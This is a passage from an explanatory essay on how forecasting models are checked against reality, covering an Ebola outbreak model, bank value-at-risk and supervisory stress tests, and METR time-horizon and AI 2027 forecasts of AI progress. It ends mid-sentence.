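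In late May Epistorm ranked countries by how likely each was to receive the next exported case, if there was one. Rwanda came first with 23.5%, followed by Tanzania with 15.5% and Kenya with 14.8%. By mid-November the virus had reached France, Kenya and Nigeria as well as Uganda, but Global.health listed no cases in Rwanda or Tanzania. That is weak evidence against the ranking, because under Epistorm's percentages three independent exports would all go to other countries about 23% of the time. The percentages were also out of date by then, because the outbreak had spread to other provinces and border closures had changed how people travelled.

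### A live estimate and the test it still needs

The estimate of 3.0 to 10.2 infections per confirmed case came from a model that the epiforecasts team reruns as new data arrive. *BVDOutbreakSize* (epiforecasts, 2026) describes how the model fits several kinds of data together, including suspected and confirmed cases, deaths, and cases exported to Uganda. The model also uses genetic evidence to limit how long ago the outbreak could have begun, so it is better able than CDC's model to tell a slow, old outbreak from a fast, recent one. Even so, ECDC gives the model's 90% interval for R0 as 1.29 to 3.06, which includes both the 2012 estimate and CDC's.

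Some of the model's starting assumptions come from McCabe and colleagues, so it is not independent of their earlier estimates. The data on suspected cases and deaths, which provided most of the information, also stopped earlier than the laboratory counts. The estimated ratio of infections to reported cases was much higher in June than in May, when McCabe and colleagues put it between 1.2 and 2.4 in their first report. Reporting had not necessarily become worse, because the June figure compares infections with laboratory-confirmed cases only, while many of the cases reported in May were suspected cases.

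Sebastian Funk, who led the evaluation in Sierra Leone, is one of the model's four authors, and the project follows much of the advice in that paper. The team publishes its code, and each release includes the data and estimates as they stood at the time. The team also forecasts the reported numbers one week ahead, so anyone can score those forecasts later.

A model can score well on forecasts of confirmed cases and still be wrong about total infections. A model with 1,000 new infections a week and 40% reporting predicts 400 confirmed cases, as does one with 4,000 infections and 10% reporting. Both could forecast next week's count equally well for months. Testing a random sample of people in the affected towns for antibodies could distinguish the two models, if the test also detects past mild infections. Antibody surveys provided this kind of check on Imperial's COVID-19 model in 2020.

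## Bank stress tests

A bank knows every evening what it gained or lost on that day's trades, so it can test its risk model about 250 times a year. Banks and regulators placed great trust in the results of these tests until 2008, when markets changed and many models failed at once. Since then, regulators have relied much more on stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in a severe scenario devised by the regulator. These scenarios rarely happen as written, so the estimates are much harder to check.

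### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. If a trading desk has a one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at that level, it should lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in 100. In the simplest model, daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ, which the bank fits to recent market data. Then

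value-at-risk = 2.33σ

To test the model, the bank looks back over 250 trading days and counts the exceedances, the days on which it lost more than the value-at-risk. The expected number for a sound model is 250 × 0.01 = 2.5. If the days are independent, a sound model has four or fewer exceedances 89% of the time, and the international Basel rules treat that as a pass. The test is fairly lenient. If losses exceed the value-at-risk on 2% of days, twice the intended rate, the model still passes about 44% of the time.

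A bigger problem is that the 250 days may all come from a calm market, and there are few independent crises to add to them. If volatility doubles and the bank keeps its old σ, its value-at-risk is only 1.16 times the new standard deviation. Losses then exceed it on 12% of days, or about 31 times in 250 days. Refitting σ to the latest 250 days helps only slowly. Five weeks after volatility doubles, σ has risen by 14%, and losses still exceed the value-at-risk on about 9% of days.

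Many firms fit similar models to the same prices, so their models tend to fail together. *Managing risk-model uncertainty through a crisis* (2020), from the risk-model vendor MSCI, reports that financial crises commonly bring many exceedances within a short time, with many funds breaching their risk limits at once. A model fitted to only the last few weeks adapts faster, but data from the previous crisis drop out of it sooner. Some firms therefore run one model that adapts quickly and one that adapts slowly, and use whichever gives the higher risk estimate.

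The losses of 2008 were also far larger than such models allowed for. With a σ of 1% for the S&P 500 index of American shares, the value-at-risk is 2.3%. The index fell 8.8% on 29 September 2008, 9.0% on 15 October and 8.9% on 1 December. Under the normal distribution, nobody should expect even one such fall in the lifetime of the universe. Anyone who held the whole index took these losses, however good their model's earlier record. Counting exceedances doesn't measure the size of these losses, because a 9% fall counts the same as a 2.4% fall.

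### From an assumed shock to a capital ratio

In a stress test, the regulator writes a scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by a quarter, without considering how likely it is. Loss models then estimate the loss rate for each type of loan, and these rates are used to calculate how much capital the bank would have left. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

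capital after the shock = capital before + income − losses

Take a bank with $10 billion of capital, $60 billion of mortgages and $40 billion of business loans. In the scenario, mortgages lose 6% of their value and business loans 9%, while the bank earns $3 billion. In billions of dollars, it ends with

10 + 3 − (0.06 × 60 + 0.09 × 40) = 5.8

The bank's capital falls from 10% of its loans to 5.8%, so it passes if the minimum is 5%. (Actual rules give riskier assets more weight.) But if mortgages would lose 8% in such a recession instead of the predicted 6%, the bank would end with 4.6% and should have failed.

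In the United States, a stress test now helps set how much capital a large bank must hold, as well as showing whether it passes. Since 2020, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has required each large bank to hold a buffer above the minimum, based on the projected fall in its capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends (Fed governor Michael Barr's 2025 speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). In the example, the projected fall is 4.2 percentage points. If the loss models are too optimistic, the bank is allowed to hold too little capital.

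### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American housing finance companies, owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of mortgages in mid-2008. From 2002 their regulator required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of mortgage losses and extreme interest rates. Economists concluded in the series *Fannie Mae Papers* that if the companies met this standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Their reported capital exceeded the requirement in all 24 quarters to June 2008. In September the government judged both insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

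Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examined how the test handled 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. The regulator had fitted its default model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. Frame and colleagues ran the model with the house prices and interest rates that followed, so wrong assumptions about either could not explain its errors. The model predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, but 2.0% to 2.5% did.

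Refitting the same equations every quarter to the latest seven years of data cut the errors after 2006 by about half. The relationship between borrowing and default had changed. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. Adding county-level unemployment and house prices improved the forecasts further, while credit scores, which lenders had come to rely on, made little difference.

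The scenario was also too mild. The law required the regulator to base it on the worst regional mortgage losses on record, which were on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. The regulator took its house-price path from one census region between 1984 and 1993. Prices on that path rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, then fell by 11% from peak to trough, whereas national prices fell by almost 18% after 2006. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so many risky loans in the test got through that period while prices were still rising.

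The next table shows what Frame and colleagues found when they repeated the test with the regulator's own scenario. The companies had to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed.

| Default model | Estimated loss in the third quarter of 2008 | When the loss first exceeded 0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Refitted every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
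| Refitted, with added variables | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

With the added variables and the actual fall in house prices, the model would have shown the shortfall in the second half of 2006, about two years before the rescue, but nobody could have known those prices then. Simple refitting would have given a warning three quarters earlier than the original model did, which is a fairer estimate of what the regulator missed.

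Even the improved test had a serious gap, because it covered only loans that the companies already held or guaranteed. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not include them. The improved model implied that if the same housing bust had come two years earlier, the companies could have survived it with no capital at all, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. In 2002, Congress's auditors had considered including future loans but advised against it because any assumption about them would be speculative. That is true, but leaving out future loans amounted to assuming that the companies would make no more bad ones.

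### The American test of 2009

In early 2009, investors could not tell which large American banks were solvent. Regulators tested 19 of them against a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected, and in May published the results for each bank by name. Ten had to raise a total of $75 billion within six months. Nine of them raised the money from private investors, and bank shares recovered.

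Actual unemployment was higher than in the adverse scenario in 2009 and lower in 2010. It averaged 9.3% and 9.6% in those years, compared with 8.9% and 10.3% in the scenario. House prices fell far less in 2009 than the 22% drop in the scenario.

The test restored confidence, but that doesn't show its loss estimates were accurate. The Treasury had offered capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately, so investors had reason to feel safer even if the estimates were wrong. Frame and colleagues call this offer critical to the test's credibility, and Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, also thinks it played a big role. The extra $75 billion in capital also made the banks safer, whether or not it was the right amount. The test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac came with no such offer and led to no increase in capital before they failed.

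### Silicon Valley Bank and the missing rate rise

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The main scenarios in the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* did not include a comparable rise in interest rates. The table compares the rates on US government debt in those scenarios with the actual rates.

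| | End of 2021 | Baseline, early 2025 | Severe scenario | Actual, early March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month rate | About 0% | 1.5% | Near 0% throughout | Nearly 5% |
| 10-year yield | About 1.5% | 2.5% | Fell to 0.75%, then rose to 1.5% | About 4% |

For a bank with many bonds, the severe scenario was better than the baseline. A ten-year bond with a yield of 1.5% gains about 7% in price if yields fall to 0.75%, and loses about 20% if they rise to 4%. The Fed had assumed an ordinary recession, in which weak demand cut inflation from 8.25% to 1.25% within three quarters. Actual inflation stayed high, and the Fed raised rates in response. The American Bankers Association noted in *2022 stress test results and emerging headwinds* that some market conditions were already tighter than in the severe scenario, where mortgage rates peaked at 3.8%.

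The Fed's 2022 test did include higher Treasury rates in a separate part that simulated a sudden market shock. But this part applied only to banks with large trading operations, and only to assets that they valued at market prices.

Silicon Valley Bank did not take the 2022 test. The Federal Reserve's review of its failure describes the bank as subject to heightened standards because of its size, but the rules gave fast-growing banks time to adjust, and its first official stress test would have been in 2024. Its absence probably made little difference, since a test with falling rates would have made its bonds look like a source of strength.

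SVB failed its internal tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, according to the Fed's review, as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). It also removed its protection against rising interest rates and changed its assumptions in ways that lowered its measured risk but not its actual risk. Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that nobody needed a stress test to see the danger, because the bank's regulatory reports already showed that it was probably insolvent at market prices. That seems right. The missing step was to multiply the value of the bonds by their percentage fall in price and act on the result.

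### Starting from failure

A *reverse stress test* starts with the bank's failure and works back to what could cause it. British regulators require banks to run them. Consider a bank with $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of bonds that lose 6% of their value for each percentage-point rise in yields. If r is that rise and L is the bank's loan losses in billions of dollars, its capital is gone when

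6r + L = 12

A two-point rise is enough without any loan losses, and a one-point rise is enough if the bank also loses $6 billion on loans. The bank's managers must then judge whether such a rise could happen. In early 2022 they could not easily have dismissed the possibility, since the ten-year yield had been above 4% throughout the 1980s and 1990s.

A reverse test has the advantage that its result doesn't depend on a regulator having thought of rising rates. But nothing forces managers to take the result seriously, and a bank that changes its assumptions after failing an ordinary test could do the same here. A reverse test also covers only the causes of failure included in its equation. The equation above omits depositors, whose withdrawals can cause a bank to fail before its losses reach $12 billion.

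Regulators can also guard against a badly chosen scenario by using several. While Barr was in charge of supervision, the Fed ran extra scenarios, including high inflation in a weak economy and the collapse of large firms that trade with banks, without tying the results to capital requirements. The Bank of England's 2025 test included the kind of rise in interest rates that the Fed's severe scenario of 2022 had left out. According to Credit Strategy's *Bank of England launches latest bank capital stress test*, the policy rate in the test rose to 8% and inflation to 10%, while house prices fell by 28%.

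No set of scenarios can cover everything. The Fed's scenarios have 28 variables, and even if each could only rise or fall, there would be more than 268 million combinations. Most would make no economic sense, but a severe scenario with sharply rising interest rates may also have seemed unlikely before 2022. A more practical approach, close to a reverse stress test, is to start with each bank's largest holdings and ask what would reduce their value.

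### Whether tests of unprecedented events are worth running

In *The Futility of Stress Testing for Unprecedented Scenarios*, Hughes (2021) doubts that stress tests help when an event has no precedent. Loss models are fitted to past losses, so without comparable ones nobody can tell a sensible projection from a foolish one. As evidence, Hughes, a risk modeller, cites his own mistaken expectations from early 2020: that Western governments would never impose strict lockdowns, that shares would take years to recover, and that many companies and homeowners would default. A projection in 2019 that a pandemic would barely hurt banks would have been close to the truth, but it would have seemed ridiculous at the time. Hughes expects tests of a massive cyberattack to be no better.

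Hughes contrasts this with the mortgage crisis of 2008, which had precedents in Japan and in many local housing busts. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac based its stress test on one of those local busts, but the test still failed. Hughes accepts that a precedent does not guarantee an accurate forecast. The case suggests that a precedent may also give false comfort, because a historical scenario looks realistic even when the loans have changed.

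The usual reply is that a stress test is meant to find weaknesses and can do so without predicting anything. Barr describes the purpose of the 2009 test this way. Whether a test can do this depends on how it calculates losses. When yields rise, the fall in a bond's price follows from arithmetic, so a test can expose that weakness even if rates have never risen so fast. The share of restaurants that would default during a lockdown depends on how owners, customers and governments behave, and Hughes is right that a model fitted to ordinary recessions can't estimate it. A bank could still find out how exposed it was, without forecasting the default rate, by adding up its loans to restaurants and working out what default rate would exhaust its capital.

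Hughes's examples also include only overestimates of losses. Banks that prepared for heavy pandemic losses would have held more capital than they needed, which is costly but does not make a bank fail. The errors at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were underestimates.

### Publishing the test in advance

In December 2024 American banking associations sued the Federal Reserve over the secrecy of parts of its stress test. In October 2025 the Fed asked for public comment on its loss models, how it designs scenarios and the scenarios for 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2025). Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, argued that the test had been opaque and too volatile from year to year, and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

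Barr voted against the proposal and predicted, in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), that banks would adapt to the published models. Suppose the models give two types of loan the following loss rates.

| | Loss rate in the published model | True loss rate in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Loan A | 4% | 4% |
| Loan B | 3% | 8% |

A bank that moves $20 billion from A to B lowers its projected losses by $200 million and raises its true losses by $800 million. The model may have been accurate on average for the loans banks held before publication, but it is no longer accurate for the loans they choose afterwards. If all banks make the same move, they also become vulnerable to the same shock.

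Barr's speech gives an example of this from the late 2010s, when the Fed disclosed less. Some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but would have become too expensive to renew once a real recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. The example shows that banks will exploit what they know about a test, but not how much more they would do so with full disclosure.

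Barr also expects public comment to make the models rigid. Banks have an incentive to object to assumptions that raise their capital requirements, but not to point out ones that are too mild, and each correction would need another round of comment. He cites the stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose regulator had to publish its model in enough detail for anyone to run it. Frame and colleagues also suspect that this requirement discouraged updates, but they mention political pressure as another likely cause. The two companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and their regulator depended on Congress for its budget. One case isn't enough to separate the effect of disclosure from that of political pressure.

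That case is also an argument for disclosure. Frame and colleagues could show what was wrong with the default model only because the regulator had published every equation and parameter. Outsiders could in principle have done the same in 2005, when refitting the model would already have raised the expected defaults. But publishing a model also makes its errors easier to exploit.

In February 2026 the Fed adopted scenarios much like those it had proposed, after receiving five comments on them. It also kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models (Federal Reserve (2026)). Barr dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), calling the frozen buffers an example of the stagnation he had predicted. The delay means that banks' requirements for 2026 reflect outdated information about their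 risks.

The June 2026 test produced the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since the 2020 reform, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. Barr had warned that three of the new loss models would have made projected capital about $115 billion higher in earlier tests, although the Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. A smaller fall could mean a weaker test, a milder scenario or safer banks. The Fed could measure the models' contribution by running the old and new versions on the same scenario and balance sheets.

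On 30 September the Fed announced its final rules, which its board had approved six to one, with Barr against (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will ask for comments every year on scenarios and important model changes. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two latest results, and it expects the changes to make requirements about 50% less volatile, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

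Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size. If X_t is a bank's result in year t, the averaged requirement changes from one year to the next by

(X_t + X_{t−1})/2 − (X_{t−1} + X_{t−2})/2 = (X_t − X_{t−2})/2

If the results vary independently around a constant level, the standard deviation of this change is exactly half that of X_t − X_{t−1}, the change without averaging. The smaller change is useful if the variation is noise, but if a bank really becomes riskier, only half of the increase reaches its requirement in the first year.

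Under an approach it announced in 2024, the Bank of England runs its main capital test every other year and keeps room to explore other risks. Its 2025 test drew on both the banks' own estimates and the central bank's. Using several models makes it less likely that every bank relies on the same mistaken one, but banks have an incentive to produce optimistic estimates.

Barr would separate the Fed's stress test from capital requirements altogether. Fixed rules would set the capital buffers, and the Fed could then change its models and scenarios freely, without disclosing them in advance. Banks would gain less from manipulating the results, but their requirements would reflect their individual risks less closely.

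A simpler safeguard is to use a balance sheet from before anyone sees the scenario. In 2022 the Fed applied its market shock to positions that banks had held on 8 October 2021, months before it published the shock, so banks could not adjust them in response. Now that drafts are open for comment, the balance sheet date would have to come before the draft. Even an earlier date would not stop banks from building up, year after year, the kinds of loans whose losses a published model underestimates.

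## Models that forecast the pace of AI progress

Central banks can fit their loss models to past recessions, but there is no record of machines taking over the work of programmers and AI researchers. Forecasters therefore extend trends in AI's existing capabilities and judge where on the trend that change would come. The best-known attempt is the timelines model published in April 2025 with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates programming and then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives within 2027. According to a later note on the scenario, 2027 was the forecasters' most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later.

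### How METR measures a time horizon

The model starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks against the clock. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the next step, which is to fit a curve for each AI that relates its chance of success to the time t a human expert needs. Such a curve can be written as

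P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the AI completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures imply a b of about 0.81, and the curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance on a task that takes a person eight hours.

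The horizon measures how hard a task is, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. METR also warns against taking an eight-hour horizon to mean that an AI can do a day of somebody's job. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the people who set the times knew no more about each project than a new contractor would.

Tasks that take humans ten times as long are not always harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models progressed through that easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some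 of the fast growth in those years may come from measuring progress in human time.

### From a trend to a date

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* predicts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolates the growth of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Its inputs are the present horizon, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, the time each doubling takes, and an assumption about whether doublings get faster. The forecasters gave each uncertain input a range of values, and a program sampled repeatedly from these ranges to produce a distribution of dates.

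Suppose that the horizon is now one hour and that a superhuman coder needs 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That takes n = log₂(167) = 7.4 doublings. In early 2025 the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. If that continues, the time needed is

7 × 7.4 ≈ 52 months

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the times are 7 months, 6.3, 5.7 and so on, and their sum is

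7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 70 × (1 − 0.459) ≈ 38 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the accelerating curve fits infinitely many doublings into 70 months and reaches an infinite horizon, which the steady curve never does. Yet the first three doublings, to a horizon of eight hours, take 21 months on the steady curve and 19 on the accelerating one. Companies release leading models months apart, so early data barely distinguish the two curves.

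The model then shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up AI research. If AI made research 1.37 times as fast as normal on average, the steady curve would also give a wait of 38 months.

The other method begins with a forecast of when AI will reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for closing the gaps between such a benchmark and real engineering. With this method, the forecaster Eli Lifland got a median of 2028, Nikola Jurkovic got 2027, and three forecasters from the company FutureSearch together got 2032. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to beyond 2050, which is so wide that few outcomes would fall outside it. When he allowed for things the model left out, his own median was 2030.

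### titotal's objections

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal (2025), objects most strongly to the accelerating curve. Some acceleration is intuitively plausible, since an engineer who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. But this intuition gives no reason to choose 10% in particular, and in the example above, 5% gives 44 months while 15% gives 33.

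With this curve, the forecast also depends oddly little on how capable AI is today. The next table repeats the example with different starting horizons, still assuming that the first doubling takes seven months.

| Horizon today | Months to 167 hours, steady | Months to 167 hours, accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 52 | 38 |
| 1 minute | 93 | 53 |
| 1 second | 134 | 61 |
| 1 nanosecond | 344 | 70 |

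On the accelerating curve, an AI that could only do tasks lasting a billionth of a second would manage month-long projects in less than six years. Nobody proposes to use the model that way, and for realistic errors the insensitivity is mild. Starting from 30 minutes instead of an hour adds about three months. But the table shows that the forecast depends mostly on the assumed 10% and little on the measurements.

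titotal's remaining complaint about the curve was that it fits the past badly. Run backwards from one hour, it needs 131 months for the previous ten doublings, whereas the steady curve needs 70. METR's measurements since 2019 are much closer to 70. One can answer that the acceleration began only recently, but then the older data can't be used to estimate how strong it is.

The forecasters conceded that a graph they had circulated was not typical of the model's runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, which relied on companies having better models internally than in public, and thought it plausible that RE-Bench should not be in the model. An update in June 2025 moved Lifland's dates somewhat later, but titotal said most of the objections still applied.

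titotal and the forecasters still disagreed about what standard a model should meet. titotal wanted a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good record against existing data before anyone used it to make decisions. The forecasters replied that theirs was the least bad model of AI timelines available, and asked which one was better. That is a fair reason to prefer their model to its rivals, but it doesn't make the forecast dates reliable, since even the best available model of something nobody has observed may be poor.

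The faulty graph later caused confusion. When METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against the accelerating model, because the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The graph was wrong about 2025, but it did not show what the model had predicted. Verifying that a published chart matches the program's output takes little effort, but nobody had done so before this chart circulated.

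### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old model with one that covers the period from the present to superintelligence. The new model forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then.

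titotal's main objection survived in a new form. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note presenting a rival model with 8 parameters, counts 33 in the AI Futures Model. One of them sets whether successive doublings get easier or harder, and changing it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. As with the sensitivity analysis of Imperial's model, a few inputs decided most of the answer.

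Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accepted that this was a serious weakness. They added that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore introduced two other starting points, company revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In their simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The wait is then

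5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The present uplift is itself in dispute. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR thought its figures too low because developers who valued AI were less willing to take part. A survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4. Putting 1.04 into the formula moves the date to spring 2030, and putting in 4 moves it to September 2027.

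The table shows when each of the three expected an Automated Coder, after adjusting for what the model omits and assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

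Forecasts based on horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

### How the forecasts have fared

The AI 2027 forecasters publicly graded their own predictions, which few modellers in the earlier cases did. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that, by February 2026, progress overall had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation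 reached $500 billion some months late.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, which the research group Epoch AI helped to analyse, respondents expected a score of 88% on the same software test by December, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

The 80% time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model that followed the scenario's timing, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph, so whether the forecast passed depends on which curve counts as the forecast. The overall grade depends on similar choices. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised it from about 0.65 to 0.75, and taking their median raised it to 0.84. By August the forecasters put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9, but they had also dropped the mid-2025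 benchmark predictions, including the miss on software bugs, so part of the improvement may come from the change in what they graded.

Measured horizons have since risen much faster than the old trend. Starting from 50 minutes in early 2025, doubling every seven months would give about 6 hours by November 2026, and the curve with 10% acceleration would give about 7.6 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by February 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new set that included longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that, on the new set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week,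 and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one scale, moved the same way. In their August 2026 update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put its rise at about 15 points a year. In November it reached a record, ahead of its earlier trend.

These results rule out a steady seven-month doubling but don't show that titotal was wrong about the curve. The horizon may be accelerating continuously, or it may have switched once from slow doubling to fast. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures that seemed to coincide with the first "reasoning" models in 2024, which would fit a single switch. Starting from a 40-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time, a steady curve reaches 167 hours in 7.4 months, and a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last reaches it in 7.0, so the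 next half-year of data will hardly distinguish them. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, a year of work, the steady curve takes 20 months to reach it and the accelerating curve takes 16.

Estimates of an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's set, where the writer had expected a factor of 4. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the estimated horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's set. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 20 equals nearly 16 months of progress.

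### What a benchmark trend leaves untested

The timelines model combines three claims: the horizon will grow along a certain curve, some length of horizon will be enough to replace programmers, and AI will meanwhile speed up the research that produces better AI. Measured horizons test only the first claim. In the earlier example, a steady curve with research running at 1.37 times normal speed and an accelerating curve with no speedup both reached a horizon of 167 hours after 38 months, so a forecaster who predicted that date exactly would still not know whether AI had sped up the research. The same non-identifiability made two different epidemics look alike in their first month.

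In their February 2026 grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the horizon was on pace with the model but judged AI's contribution to research to be behind it, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November they concluded that the contribution had moved ahead of the scenario.

They changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used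 to build the models, did not explain this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 gives an acceleration due to AI of about 1.7 times.

That is the model's most important input, but the estimate is fragile. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave total accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. With the same 80% share, AI's part would range from 1.1 to 2.5. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check it.

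Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They responded by keeping only the model runs that matched the acceleration, much as CDC kept only the Ebola runs that matched an assumed death toll. The median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI, became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and all the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

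Filtering treats METR's uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose someone trusted the model's 4%, and thought that an assessment like METR's would come out this high one time in ten when the truth was lower. The chance that the acceleration really was that large would then be

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 29%

Lifland and colleagues think the model was wrong, though they reached no firm conclusion about why. Anyone who agrees need not accept the 4%. But the runs that survived the filter would then come from a model that had just failed its most relevant test, so February 2027 would deserve less weight than the simpler extrapolations.

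### Observations that would test the mechanism

A large effect on overall progress should leave traces elsewhere. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers would have to be. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the growth, then doubling the total while compute grows as before means that algorithms must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If progress depends equally on labour and experiments,

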